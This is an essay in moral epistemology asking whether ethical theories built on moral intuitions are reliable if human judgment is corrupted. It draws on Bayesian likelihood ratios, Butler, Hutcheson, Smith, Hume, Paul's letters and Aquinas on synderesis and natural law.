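# Can Moral Intuitions Ground a Reliable Ethical Theory if Human Judgment Is Corrupted?

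## The argument from corrupted judgment

Ethical theories are general accounts of what makes acts right or wrong, and philosophers usually test them against cases. Suppose a sheriff can prevent riots that will kill hundreds of people only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Most people think this seems wrong. Utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the available one that produces the most happiness overall, implies that the sheriff should do it, at least if nobody will ever find out. Critics of utilitarianism therefore treat the intuition that it is wrong as evidence that the theory is false.

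That practice rests on the assumption that what seems wrong tends to be wrong. Some Christian theologians have doubted this because they believe sin damages thinking as well as conduct. Others doubt it on secular grounds, citing evolution, self-interest, upbringing and the ordinary biases that psychologists study. If any of these doubts is sound, a theory made to fit people's moral judgments may repeat the errors in those judgments. The question belongs to moral epistemology, the study of whether and how anyone can know moral truths.

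H. J. McCloskey published the sheriff case in 1963, and the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart answered it in his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). Utilitarians could reply that frame-ups come to light, and that the loss of confidence in the law would do more harm than the riots. But a critic can always revise the story to block this reply, for instance by giving the sheriff excellent evidence that the fraud will stay hidden. Smart was not happy about it, but he conceded that a consistent utilitarian must then say the sheriff ought to frame the man.

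A similar case shows how philosophers get from such reactions to a theory. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) imagined a judge who can save five hostages from a mob only by framing an innocent person. She compared him with the driver of a runaway tram, who can steer it away from five men onto a track where it will kill one. Both choices exchange one life for five, yet steering the tram seems right and framing an innocent person seems appalling. The horror might be a reaction to the corruption of a court, so Foot changed the story to one in which a private individual kills an innocent person and passes him off as the criminal, and it seemed just as horrifying. Using these reactions as a scientist uses observations, she concluded that the duty not to injure people is generally stricter than the duty to help them, a principle that fits her reactions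 to both the judge and the driver.

### Intuitions and defeaters

Someone has a moral intuition when a moral claim seems true to them on considering it, before any argument for it. An intuition differs from a belief because a claim can still seem true to a person who rejects it. Huemer (2008), in *Revisionary Intuitionism*, gives the example of an axiom of early set theory that still seems right to people who know it leads to contradictions. Bedke gives a moral example in *Intuitionism in Ethics*, a survey of the field. Many philosophers who have argued themselves into judging acts solely by their consequences no longer believe that it is wrong to take a healthy person's organs, without consent, to save five others, but they probably still have the intuition that it is.

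An intuition also differs from a gut feeling, because a claim such as "It is wrong to frame him" can be true or false and a shudder cannot. Bedke therefore distinguishes intuitions from hunches, guesses and blind impulses, and he doubts that psychologists who define an intuition as a sudden feeling of like or dislike are studying the same thing. This boundary is disputable, since some philosophers hold that emotions themselves present moral claims, as indignation presents an injustice. The distinction may also protect intuitions less than it seems to, because people can sincerely report a sentiment or a familiar opinion as an intuition. Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century moral philosopher from whom Bedke takes part of his list, warned that people easily mistake vague sentiments and familiar opinions for insight.

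Moral intuitionism is the view that a person can be justified in some moral beliefs without inferring them from other beliefs. Intuitionists need not claim that these beliefs are infallible, or that humans have a special organ for detecting right and wrong. Huemer defends a strong version, that all justification for evaluative beliefs ultimately comes from intuition, and combines it with moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or feels about them. For a realist, torturing puppies would remain wrong even if everyone came to approve of it. But realism also implies that an intuition can be false no matter how many people share it.

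A way of forming beliefs is reliable to the extent that it tends to produce true ones. Corruption here means any lasting condition, whatever its cause, that makes a person's moral judgment less responsive to moral truth. A lifelong bias toward one's own interests might count, but one sleepless night would not.

Evidence of corruption is what epistemologists call a defeater, a reason to give up a belief. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to distrust its source. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* gives an example of each. Mary believes she sees a sheep in a field, but the owner tells her that there are no sheep there, which rebuts her belief. A visitor to a factory sees widgets that look red on an assembly line, then learns that red lamps are shining on them. This undercuts the visitor's belief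 that the widgets are red by removing the reason for it, without showing that they are another colour. Defeat can also be partial, since McGrath, in *Undercutting Defeat*, counts a reduction in the support for a belief as defeat, as well as its complete loss.

Smart's discussion of the sheriff suggests both a rebutting and an undercutting defeater. If the sheriff refuses to frame the man, hundreds of people will die painfully. That is a reason to think the refusal is wrong, and so a rebutting defeater. Smart also remarks that people would dislike and fear anyone tough enough to go through with the frame-up, even if he acted rightly, because he would be dangerous on other occasions. If that fear explains why the frame-up seems wrong, the intuition is undercut, because it is a response to the sheriff's character and is poor evidence about his act.

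Huemer holds that only another moral intuition can rebut a moral intuition, but a fact about psychology or history can undercut one. A person who discovers that her conviction about incest came from biological or cultural programming has a reason not to rely on it, but she has learned nothing about whether incest is permissible. Science can therefore remove evidence for an ethical theory without supplying any new moral evidence.

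### The argument in five steps

The worry about corrupted judgment can now take the form of an argument:

1. An ethical theory is no better supported than the evidence for it.
2. That evidence consists largely of moral intuitions.
3. The faculty that produces moral intuitions is corrupt.
4. We have no independent check on that faculty.
5. So no ethical theory built on moral intuitions is reliable.

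The four premises support a slightly weaker conclusion than the one stated, namely that nobody has good reason to think a theory built on bad evidence is reliable. Such a theory might still be true by luck, and it would then give right answers to anyone who followed it. For a person deciding what to do, though, having no good reason to think a theory reliable is nearly as bad as knowing that it isn't.

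Few people would deny outright that a theory is only as well supported as its evidence. But this still allows a body of evidence to support a conclusion more strongly than any single item in it could. Several weak witnesses who independently tell the same story, for example, can together make a strong case. Defenders of reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and judgments about cases to each other until they cohere, may similarly argue that the theory that organises all our intuitions is less shaky than each intuition alone. This reply depends on the intuitions being independent of each other. If one cause has distorted them all in the same direction, their agreement adds little support.

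Smart was inclined to deny the second premise, that the evidence for a theory consists largely of intuitions. He proposed that a utilitarian should test particular feelings by the general principle rather than the reverse. He argued that observations in science are more secure than the theories they test, but that nobody has shown that a feeling about one sheriff deserves more notice than a feeling about happiness in general. He added that the particular feeling may be left over from childhood conditioning, though he acknowledged that approval of the utilitarian principle may come from conditioning too. But if the principle is appealing because it seems true when one considers it, that appeal is a moral intuition as defined above, and Smart has replaced many intuitions about cases with one very general intuition.

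A more thorough denial would base ethics on something other than intuition, such as revelation or facts about human nature. Its defenders would then have to explain how these bear on what people ought to do without tacitly appealing to intuition.

Of the argument's premises, the claim that the faculty is corrupt needs the most evidence, and its strength depends most on how it is worded. Huemer sets out four grounds for suspicion: intuitions conflict with one another, they follow the believer's culture, they favour what would have helped human ancestors reproduce, and they are influenced by emotion and self-interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* adds the influence of social ideology and states such as abnormal fear or depression. None of this shows that a given intuition is mistaken. Stating the sceptic's case, Huemer draws a comparison with juries, from which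 courts exclude the defendant's relatives without proving that they would judge unfairly, because the risk is great enough. The comparison is a good one, but a court can replace the defendant's brother with someone who has no stake in the case. On some moral questions, such as how much the well-off owe to the poor, everybody has a stake as either a possible giver or a possible recipient.

Philosophers disagree about how much suspicion it takes to undermine trust in an intuition. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a critic of intuitionism, likens relying on intuitions that vary between people to drawing one thermometer at random from a box of a hundred, some of which are known to be faulty. He holds that nobody should trust the reading without checking the thermometer. Bedke thinks this is overstated, because other people's reports of seeing something different do not always destroy one's reason to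 trust one's own eyes. He also reports a reply by Nathan Ballantyne and Joshua Thurow, who argue that a person may sometimes be able to satisfy herself that the distorting factors do not apply to a particular intuition. She can then trust it again without corroboration.

This leads to the premise that moral intuitions cannot be checked independently. A ruler can show that two lines that look unequal are the same length, but no comparable instrument measures wrongness. Sharon Street, a philosopher who has pressed this point against moral realism, observes that when we reflect on our values, we always assess some evaluative judgments by relying on others. If the original judgments were contaminated, she argues, so are the ones we use to assess them. Huemer replies that some of the evidence we can use comes from outside morality. Psychological evidence that self-interest sways judgment lets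 a critic identify and discount suspect intuitions without relying on any view about which acts are wrong. This seems right, but showing that some intuitions have a disreputable source does not show that the remaining ones are true, since they have been screened only for the biases that somebody thought to look for.

The argument assumes that there is a moral truth for judgment to miss, so it looks different to someone who rejects moral realism. A cultural relativist holds that moral truth varies from one society to another. If local standards make polygamy wrong in a society, then growing up under those standards is a good way to learn that it is wrong there, so Huemer says that culture's influence on intuition poses no problem for the relativist. But relativism has trouble accounting for moral disagreement between cultures. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if each party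 to a moral dispute is making a true claim about its own culture, they are talking about different things and do not disagree, even though they appear to.

A non-cognitivist holds that moral claims express attitudes or prescriptions and do not describe moral facts, so intuitions cannot track moral reality well or badly. We can still ask whether an attitude is justified. It may rest on a factual error, clash with the person's other attitudes, or be one that she would disown if she learned how she came by it, and a non-cognitivist can call any of these a defect. But on this view, people could not all be informed and consistent and still be wrong. Smart thought that non-cognitivism would make the difference between ethics and science quite plausible, but he had a separate worry about conflicting moral feelings. He suggested that people have probably undergone many incompatible moral conditionings,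 and that their feelings may be so chaotic that no ethical system would satisfy everyone, or even one person at different times.

### What different kinds of corruption do to evidence

Judgment can be corrupted in different ways, and the damage to an ethical theory depends heavily on how it is corrupted.

Some corruption affects the will but not knowledge. A thief who clearly sees that stealing is wrong but steals anyway has sound judgment, and his intuitions are as reliable as anyone's. Corruption of the will makes intuitions worse evidence only when it also distorts judgment. Huemer gives the example of a person who would feel obliged to give up some favourite foods if animals' interests counted morally. She has a motive to find it implausible that they count, and this motive may influence her judgment without her noticing.

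Corruption may also be total or partial. It is total if a person's intuitions do not favour the truth on any subject. Partial corruption may make intuitions somewhat less accurate on every subject, which weakens the evidence for every theory without destroying it. It may also make them much less accurate on some subjects, such as one's own family, and leave the others unaffected. People can then still rely on their intuitions about the unaffected subjects, provided they can tell which those are. The argument therefore works only if corruption is total, or if it is partial and nobody can tell where it occurs.

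Four kinds of error can corrupt judgment. Noise is error that varies at random between people or occasions. Bias is error in the same direction each time. A judgment is insensitive if it would have been the same whether or not the claim were true. Inversion is a tendency to judge the opposite of the truth, so that permissible acts seem wrong more often than wrong acts do.

Probability theory gives a way of measuring what each does to evidence. Write P(seems wrong | is wrong) for the probability that an act seems wrong to a given judge if it is in fact wrong, and P(seems wrong | is not wrong) for the probability that it seems wrong if it is not. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence,

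odds that the act is wrong, after the evidence = odds before × P(seems wrong | is wrong) / P(seems wrong | is not wrong)

Suppose an act seems wrong to a judge with probability 0.9 if it is wrong and 0.3 if it is not. If the probability that the act is wrong starts at 0.5, the odds are 1 to 1. When the act seems wrong to this judge, the odds are multiplied by 0.9/0.3, or 3, so they become 3 to 1 and the probability rises to 0.75. Counting cases gives the same result. Of 100 acts, half of them wrong, 45 of the wrong ones and 15 of the others will seem wrong to this judge, so 45 of the 60 acts that seem wrong, or three quarters, are wrong.

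The probabilities are best read as shares of a range of acts. Many realists hold that basic moral truths could not have been otherwise, and on their view it is hard to make sense of asking how framing an innocent person would have seemed if it had been permissible. But we can sensibly ask how many permissible acts seem wrong to somebody.

The table applies the same calculation to several judges, using invented figures. The noisy judge is the sound judge with half the verdicts replaced by coin tosses, and the severe judge is biased towards condemnation.

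| Judge | P(seems wrong, if wrong) | P(seems wrong, if not wrong) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of wrongness if the act seems wrong | Probability of wrongness if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Noisy | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.75 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Severe | 0.98 | 0.6 | 1.63 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Insensitive | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Inverted | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.88 |

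Random error pulls the ratio towards 1, where a verdict carries no information, but does not by itself push it past 1. Averaging the verdicts of many independent judges can recover some of the lost information, because their random errors tend to cancel.

Bias affects the evidence differently from noise. The severe judge's condemnation of an act is slightly weaker evidence than the noisy judge's. But when the severe judge finds nothing wrong, that is the strongest evidence of innocence in the table, because someone so ready to condemn rarely overlooks a real wrong. The same reasoning supports Huemer's proposal for screening intuitions. He argues that self-interest, culture and evolution each bias judgment in a predictable direction, so an intuition that goes against the bias is not open to the same suspicion. If a rich man has the intuition that the rich ought to give away most of their money,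 self-interest is a poor explanation for it.

The insensitive judge condemns nine in ten wrong acts, but also nine in ten permissible ones. The probability that an act is wrong therefore stays at 0.5 whatever the verdict, and collecting more such verdicts does not help. This is the worst condition for an ethical theory, worse than inversion. When an act seems wrong to an inverted judge, the probability that it is wrong falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so anyone who knows about the inversion can learn from the judge by believing the opposite.

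Judgment can be wrong most of the time without being inverted. Huemer imagines a detective who questions six witnesses separately about the number plate of a getaway car. Two give the same number and the other four give four different ones. Most of the witnesses are wrong, but the number on which two agree is probably correct. If each witness is right a third of the time and there are a million possible plates, a witness is roughly 500,000 times as likely to name a given number when it is the true one as when it is not. Huemer suggests that moral intuitions might be like this, with a true minority that cohere and a false majority that do not. That may hold for large sets of moral judgments, which can go wrong in many different ways, but it does not hold for a single verdict on the sheriff. Framing the man is either wrong or not, so any two people who are mistaken about it will agree.

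The initial probability of 0.5 was also chosen for convenience. A convinced utilitarian might begin with a probability of only 0.1 that the frame-up is wrong. The sound judge's verdict then raises it to 0.25, so the utilitarian can accept the intuition as evidence and still think the sheriff should go ahead with the frame-up. Much of the dispute over cases like McCloskey's may come from different starting probabilities rather than from disagreement about how far to trust intuition.

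Believing the opposite of what an inverted judge reports helps only someone who knows that the judge is inverted, and finding that out would require a set of acts whose moral status was already established by other means. Suppose a person cannot tell whether her own faculty is the sound one in the table or the inverted one, and gives each possibility a probability of one half. Then an act has a probability of 0.6 of seeming wrong to her, the average of 0.9 and 0.3, whether or not it is wrong, so her likelihood ratio is 1. Although either faculty would be informative if she knew which she had, her intuitions now give her no more evidence than an insensitive judge's would. If she can raise the probability that her faculty is sound to 0.8, the ratio rises to about 1.9 and her intuitions provide some evidence again. Most of the force of the argument from corrupted judgment thus comes from its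 two middle claims taken together, that the faculty is corrupt and that no independent check exists. A reply that gave people even modest grounds for thinking their judgment sound would restore part of the evidence.

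## Inferring the moral order from human nature

Human nature might supply such grounds. People approve of some acts and condemn others, feel guilty about things that nobody saw them do, and resent a deliberate injury more than an accident. In the eighteenth century, several British philosophers took these reactions as evidence of how people ought to live, much as an anatomist might conclude from the structure of the eye that it is for seeing. Thomas Aquinas had already drawn principles of natural law from natural human inclinations in the thirteenth century. But if sin or self-interest has damaged the human moral faculty, the damage affects both these reactions and the philosopher's ability to interpret them.

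### Butler's argument

In *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726), the Anglican clergyman Joseph Butler defended the ancient saying that virtue consists in following nature. He had to answer the objection that anger and greed are natural too, so a man who gives in to them also seems to follow his nature, and the virtuous have no business blaming him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Joseph Butler’s Moral Philosophy*, Butler replied by separating three senses of "nature". The word can mean any motive that people have, whichever motive is strongest, or the motive that has the right to govern the others. Butler thought that nature is a guide only in the last sense.

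Butler begins by listing people's motives, which are particular passions such as hunger and anger, self-love (a general concern for their own happiness), and goodwill towards others. People also have conscience, the capacity to look back on their own motives and acts and approve or disapprove of them. To show that conscience exists, he imagines a man who helps an innocent person in distress and later, in a rage, does terrible harm to a friend who has given him no cause. When the man thinks about both acts calmly, leaving aside their consequences for himself, he cannot regard them in the same way.

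Human nature also includes how its parts are related, though. Someone could know every piece of a dismantled watch and still not know what a watch is until he saw how the pieces fit together to tell the time. Butler thinks that human motives likewise form a system with a purpose, and that the most important relation within it is the authority of conscience over the rest.

To show that authority differs from strength, Butler first compares self-love with appetite. An animal that follows bait into a trap acts according to its nature, but a man who foresees his ruin and rushes into it for a moment's pleasure acts against his. Butler concludes that this is because self-love is superior to appetite in kind, whichever happens to be stronger. The man's act can't be unnatural merely because it went against one of his motives, since holding back would have gone against another. Nor did he resist his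 strongest motive, since appetite won. Butler thinks conscience is superior in the same way, because judging and directing the other motives is part of the very idea of it. A passion that overpowers conscience therefore has no right to rule, like a usurper who has seized a government.

If the strength of an impulse alone determined whether acting on it was natural, a man who murdered his father on a strong enough impulse would have acted as naturally as a dutiful son. Butler thinks nobody could accept that on calm reflection. It follows that acting against conscience is unnatural even if people do it every day, just as a stopped watch was still made to tell the time even if every other watch in town has stopped too.

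Butler's argument is hard to refute by pointing to thefts and cruelties, because he already allows that people often act against their conscience. He therefore has an answer to corruption of the will. But showing that conscience has authority does not show that it is accurate. It could have the right to govern and still misjudge what is right, just as a lawful government can be badly misinformed.

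Butler also claims that conscience is accurate. In the third sermon he says that almost any fair man, in almost any circumstance, will find the true answer if he asks himself whether what he is about to do is right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Joseph Butler* takes him to mean a common core of civilised standards, with some differences remaining. Butler offers little evidence for this accuracy beyond his own confidence. His example of the murdered father also relies on the reader's conscience to make the two acts seem so different. That is a fair reply to someone who merely ignores his conscience, but it cannot reassure anyone who wonders whether conscience is sound.

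Nicholas Sturgeon, a twentieth-century critic, found a further problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. Butler seems to hold that an act is wrong because it is unnatural, and unnatural because it goes against a higher motive. When conscience condemns an act, that higher motive could be conscience itself, but then the explanation is circular. The only other candidate is self-love, but then conscience adds nothing to it and has no authority of its own. Terence Penelhum replied that Butler thought acts were right or wrong independently of whether they were natural. This avoids the circularity, but it also means that studying human nature can at most identify the faculty to consult and cannot by itself establish what is right.

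### A creator who vouches for the moral sense

A good God might close this gap if he designed the faculty to find the truth. Interpreters disagree about whether Butler's argument needs God. *Essays Toward an Interpretation of Butler's Ethics*, a doctoral dissertation, finds his case quite strong given the theological assumptions he shared with his audience. It also takes the human nature he describes to be our original nature. If that is right, and human nature has since become corrupt, then no living person is an undamaged example of it.

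Francis Hutcheson gave God a more explicit role. In *An Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue* (1725), he argued that people have a moral sense, a natural tendency to approve of benevolence whether or not they gain by it. We despise a traitor who sells us his country, even though he may be as useful to us as a hero who defends ours. Hutcheson thought God could have given us a sense that approved of something other than benevolence, but that a benevolent God would not have done so, because such a sense would have worked against the happiness he wanted for his creatures.

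If this is sound, it gives people the independent assurance that they lack according to the argument from corrupted judgment. But suppose a malicious creator had made people who approve of malice. They would find evidence of his malice in the misery around them, admire him for it, and conclude that such an excellent being must have given them a trustworthy moral sense. Anyone who trusts the moral sense because God is good, and believes God is good because the moral sense approves of him, reasons in the same way.

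Hutcheson could reply that calling God "benevolent" is not a moral judgment, because he means only that God wants others to be happy. In that case his argument shows that the moral sense promotes happiness. To show that the sense is also accurate, he would have to assume that whatever promotes happiness is right, and the sheriff's frame-up is a reason to doubt that.

Hutcheson recognized part of the difficulty in *Illustrations on the Moral Sense* (1728). He considered the objection that a moral sense might be disordered, as a sick man's palate may dislike good food, so we would need to use reason to determine what is good before we could know whether the sense was healthy. He answered that we call food sweet or bitter according to how it tastes to people in ordinary health, without using reason to determine how it ought to taste. This answer makes the ordinary condition the standard, so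 it doesn't help if the ordinary condition is itself corrupt.

David Hume rejected the appeal to purposes altogether. In a 1739 letter to Hutcheson, he complained that Hutcheson's use of "natural" depended on what human beings are for. He asked whether that was happiness or virtue, this life or the next, and thought such questions were endless. In the third book of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), he observed that writers on morality begin by describing God or human affairs, then move without explanation from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be. He could not see how anyone could deduce the second from the first.

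Hume's point rules out deducing "this is wrong" from "people condemn this". It does less damage to an argument that treats condemnation as evidence, because evidence need not entail what it supports. Sturgeon (2006), in *Ethical naturalism*, compares the gap between "is" and "ought" with the gap between behaviour and states of mind. A description of someone's groans doesn't logically imply that he is in pain, but we can often reasonably infer that he is. That inference relies on a background belief that groans usually go with pain. The moral inference needs a similar belief that condemnation usually goes with wrongness, which anyone who thinks human moral judgment is corrupt will deny.

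Butler might avoid Hume's objection in another way. To say that conscience has authority is already to say that people ought to obey it, so he would be deriving an "ought" from an "ought". But he could then no longer claim to have found his premise simply by observing human beings.

### Smith's impartial spectator

Adam Smith, a student of Hutcheson's and a friend of Hume's, proposed a corrective that people can apply themselves. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), he argued that we judge our own conduct by trying to see it as an impartial spectator would, someone who understands the situation but has no stake in it.

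Adam Smith knew that the sentiments of real spectators go wrong. In the last edition of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, in 1790, he added a chapter called *Of the Corruption of Our Moral Sentiments*, which blamed this corruption chiefly on people's disposition to admire the rich and powerful and to despise or neglect the poor. He thought that respect for wealth resembles respect for virtue so closely that careless observers mistake one for the other. He also thought that people resent a poor man's single lapse more than a man of fashion's constant and open contempt for the same rules. Liu (2023), in *Smith at 300*, reads the chapter as raising a problem about knowledge more than a complaint about commercial society. The problem is how anyone can know whether she admires someone for his virtue or his money.

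Whether imagining a spectator helps depends on the error. A man dividing an inheritance with his sister may see that he has taken too much when he asks how the division would look to a stranger. He errs because his own interests are at stake, so the change of viewpoint can remove the error. Smith admits that this can fail, since selfish passion sometimes leads "the man within the breast", his name for the imagined judge, to misreport the facts even when a real impartial observer is present. He thought the danger was greatest when the only spectators at hand are partial, as they are for citizens of a country at war.

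Admiration of the rich is harder to correct because, as Smith himself remarks in the chapter on corruption, most people admire wealth, and usually without gaining anything by it. Someone with no stake in a quarrel between a lord and his servant may therefore still favour the lord. A judge who also admires the rich will probably imagine a spectator who does too. He could stipulate that the spectator is free of every distortion, but to work out what that spectator would think, he would first have to know what the distortions are.

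Smith's second remedy was the general rules that people form by noticing what they approve and condemn in others. A man furious with an enemy may think killing him would be a small revenge. But he has seen other people take such revenge and found it horrible, and the rule he formed then may hold him back. The rule helps because he formed it while he was calm. A society's rules will still contain any mistakes its members make when they are calm.

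Part of Smith's diagnosis does not depend on an imagined spectator. People judge the same debauchery differently when only the man's rank changes. If rank makes no moral difference, at least one of those judgments must be mistaken. Most people today would agree that rank makes no difference, but that is a moral claim, and the comparison alone does not show whether people judge the poor man too harshly or the rich man too leniently.

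### Telling function from damage

Anyone who calls a faculty damaged needs some idea of how it works when undamaged. This is easy with watches, because people make them for a known purpose and can check them against the sun. It is much less clear what counts as a properly working conscience. The natural answer is that a sound conscience approves of what is right and condemns what is wrong, but nobody can apply that standard without already knowing a good deal about right and wrong.

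One could try to define proper function without using moral terms. Hutcheson's appeal to the ordinary condition does this, but Butler was right that what commonly happens is irrelevant, since a defect can be universal. Every healthy human eye, for example, has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the retina, and this does not improve anyone's vision. One could instead define proper function by what a disposition does for society. Smith thought admiration of the rich was necessary to maintain social ranks and order, so by this standard it functions properly. He could call it a corruption only because he also held the moral belief that only wisdom and virtue deserve this kind of respect.

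Partiality to kin is a good test of the difficulty. Suppose a mother can rescue either her own child or two children she doesn't know from a fire, and she rescues her own. Many people think she has done nothing wrong, and some would think less of her if she had hesitated. In the first sermon, Butler treats parental love as part of the design. Affection moves a parent to provide for his children, and the thought that this is right keeps him doing so when affection alone would not be enough. Children need somebody in particular to look after them, so a good designer might have arranged things this way.

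William Godwin took the opposite view in *An Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793). He imagined a fire in which one could save either Fénelon, an archbishop and author whose work would benefit thousands, or Fénelon's chambermaid. He held that one should save Fénelon even if the chambermaid were one's own mother. On this view, the pull towards one's mother is a bias that a just person overcomes.

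Butler and Godwin could agree about all the psychological facts. Family feeling is strong and widespread, and it usually survives calm reflection, but this would be true whether it were a designed feature or a universal defect. Imagining oneself in another person's place does not settle the question either. The mother will probably approve of saving one's own child if she imagines herself as another parent in the same position, but probably not if she imagines herself as one of the two children left behind. To decide whose place to take, she needs a view about whose claims count, which is what Godwin and his opponents disagree about. A formal version of this ambiguity arises in attempts to make machines infer people's values from their behaviour.

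Family feeling plainly damages judgment in some cases. In his tenth sermon, on self-deceit, Butler remarks that people readily admit to partial judgment where friends and relations are concerned. If a father thinks his untalented son is the best candidate for a post, anyone can expose the mistake by testing the candidates, without relying on a moral premise. But the tests cannot show whether the father would be wrong to favour his son once he knows the truth.

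Butler's best reply to the difficulty comes from the biblical story on which he based that sermon. King David had committed adultery with Bathsheba and had her husband killed, and for nearly a year he seems to have felt no remorse. The prophet Nathan then told him about a rich man who took a poor man's only lamb to feed a guest. David furiously declared that the rich man deserved to die, and Nathan replied that David was that man. David could see what was wrong with his judgment without a theory of proper function, because his conscience worked well on a case in which he had no stake, and that verdict exposed its failure in his own case. When only some judgments are damaged, people can use the sound ones to find the damaged ones.

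Butler draws practical advice from this, such as asking which part of one's character an enemy would attack. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also recommends imagining someone else in one's own place, and oneself in the place of the person affected. He concedes that people can apply this rule dishonestly, but thinks that even a poor attempt may reveal more than no attempt. He also thinks people can act without certainty, because a course of action can be obligatory when it is merely more likely to be good than the alternatives. He therefore needs only modest grounds for thinking conscience sound, rather than proof, for its verdicts to count as evidence, and cases like David's may provide those grounds.

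The reply works well against errors that favor the judge's own interests, which may be a large share of all moral errors. It assumes that when someone judges one way as a party and another way as an onlooker, the onlooker's judgment is more likely to be right. This is plausible because the party has an obvious motive for getting it wrong. But the method cannot expose a mistake that the person makes in both roles. Butler admits that a man whose temper is formed to ambition or covetousness may approve of these vices in other people too. If David had believed that the powerful may take whatever they like, the story of the lamb would not have made him angry, and Nathan could not have used his reaction to show him his own guilt.

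## The fallen observer: sin and moral knowledge

Nathan could correct David because David's conscience still worked when he judged a stranger. Christian theologians disagree about how much of anyone's conscience still works. They call sin's damage to human thinking and knowing the noetic effects of sin, and traditionally trace it to the Fall, the first humans' disobedience to God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sin in Christian Thought* (2021) distinguishes sinful acts from sinful dispositions, and both from a sinful condition that people have from birth. If there is such a condition, a person's judgment may be damaged before she has done anything wrong. In the harshest version of the doctrine, fallen people cannot tell right from wrong at all. Most theologians have not gone that far, partly because of what Paul wrote about people who had never read the Jewish scriptures.

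### The disputed passages

In Romans 1:18–32, Paul argues that ungodly people have no excuse, because they know of God from the created world but suppress this truth and worship images instead. Their thinking becomes futile, and God gives them up to a "debased mind" and to vices that include envy, murder and disobedience to parents. Paul adds that they know God's decree that such conduct deserves death, yet persist in it and approve of others who do the same.

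Paul's reference to a debased mind suggests that sin has corrupted judgment, while the last verse suggests that sinners still know right from wrong. Jeon's *The Heart Knows but Will Not Yield* builds on the last verse, arguing that Paul is describing resistance to a known truth, driven by fear, shame and pride, rather than ignorance. Jeon relies partly on the Greek verb for "know", which he takes to mean knowing something thoroughly. One verb is weak evidence for so strong a claim, and Douglas Moo, a commentator whom Jeon cites on the grammar, concludes only that people generally have some awareness that these acts are wrong. The approval that Paul mentions is also ambiguous, because people who applaud a murder may be hypocrites who know it is wrong, or their moral judgment may be so corrupted that they sincerely approve of it.

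Beaupre (2026), in *Does Romans 1:18–21 Teach Natural Theology*, reads the passage as Paul's explanation of why humanity deserves condemnation. That explanation requires only that people know enough to be guilty, so Paul may not have been trying to settle how well they would judge a hard case.

In Romans 2:14–15, Paul says that Gentiles, who do not have the law of Moses, sometimes do by nature what it requires. He adds that its requirements are written on their hearts and that their conscience accuses or excuses them. Seifrid, in *Natural Revelation and the Purpose of the Law in Romans*, takes him to mean that Gentiles fully possess the knowledge of God's will because they belong to the created order. Mathewson (1999) argues instead that people are born with the ability to grasp the law but not with the law itself. An ability can go untrained or be badly trained, so his reading leaves more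 room for moral error.

Both scholars assume that these Gentiles need not be Christians. Augustine once suggested that they were Gentile converts, on whose hearts God had rewritten a law that sin had erased, and the twentieth-century theologian Karl Barth also took them to be Christians. If they were, the passage is no evidence that non-Christians know the moral law. Collins (2010), in *Echoes of Aristotle in Romans 2:14–15*, finds allusions to three of Aristotle's phrases in the passage. If he is right, the allusions favour the view that these Gentiles need not be Christians, since Aristotle was not a Christian.

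Ephesians 4:17–18 is the most pessimistic of the three. The writer, traditionally Paul, tells Christians not to live like the Gentiles, whose minds are futile, whose understanding is darkened, and whose ignorance separates them from the life of God. But he attributes this ignorance to hardness of heart, and he may mean ignorance of God more than of right and wrong.

### Synderesis and conscience

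Medieval theologians distinguished synderesis from conscience to explain how people could keep a moral sense and still go badly wrong. The word "synderesis" comes from a passage in which the biblical scholar Jerome described a spark of conscience that even Cain kept after murdering his brother. Chalmers (2009), in *Conscience in Context*, credits the first treatise on conscience to Philip the Chancellor, a thirteenth-century theologian in Paris, and traces the discussion from him to Thomas Aquinas.

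For Aquinas, synderesis is reason's permanent grasp of the first principles of conduct, and conscience is the act of applying them. He mentions heretics who refuse to swear oaths. Such a heretic reasons that he must do nothing God forbids, that God forbids all oaths, and that he must therefore refuse. The first premise comes from synderesis and is sound, but his conscience errs because the second is false.

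In his *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas applies the same scheme to natural law, the part of morality that people can know by reason. Its first principle is that good is to be done and evil avoided. Reason also recognises as good the things people are naturally inclined towards, such as staying alive, bringing up children, living in society and knowing the truth about God. Aquinas thinks everybody knows the most general principles. People derive secondary precepts from them, such as the duty to return goods held for safekeeping.

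Secondary precepts can fail in two ways. Sometimes the precept has a genuine exception, as when the owner wants his goods back to make war on one's country. At other times the precept holds but people do not know it, because passion, bad habits or a bad natural disposition has perverted their reason. Aquinas's example, in the standard English translation, is that the ancient Germans saw nothing wrong in theft, although it is expressly contrary to natural law. He cites Julius Caesar for this.

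The example is narrower than it looks. According to The Underground Thomist's *What About Those Ignorant German Tribesmen?*, Aquinas's word *latrocinium* means banditry, and Caesar reports only that the Germans saw no disgrace in raids outside their own territory. The article adds that the Germans burned thieves as offerings to the gods, but Caesar tells that story about the Gauls. On this account, the raiders knew it was wrong to plunder a neighbour but did not count other tribes as neighbours. People can make this kind of mistake while fully convinced of the rule.

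Aquinas also considered whether sin could erase natural law altogether. Augustine's reading of Romans 2, which Aquinas knew through a commentator's note, was that guilt had blotted the law of justice out of the human heart. Aquinas replied that nothing can remove the first principles from anyone's mind, though desire may prevent a person from applying them to a particular action. But bad arguments, bad customs and corrupt habits can blot out the secondary precepts.

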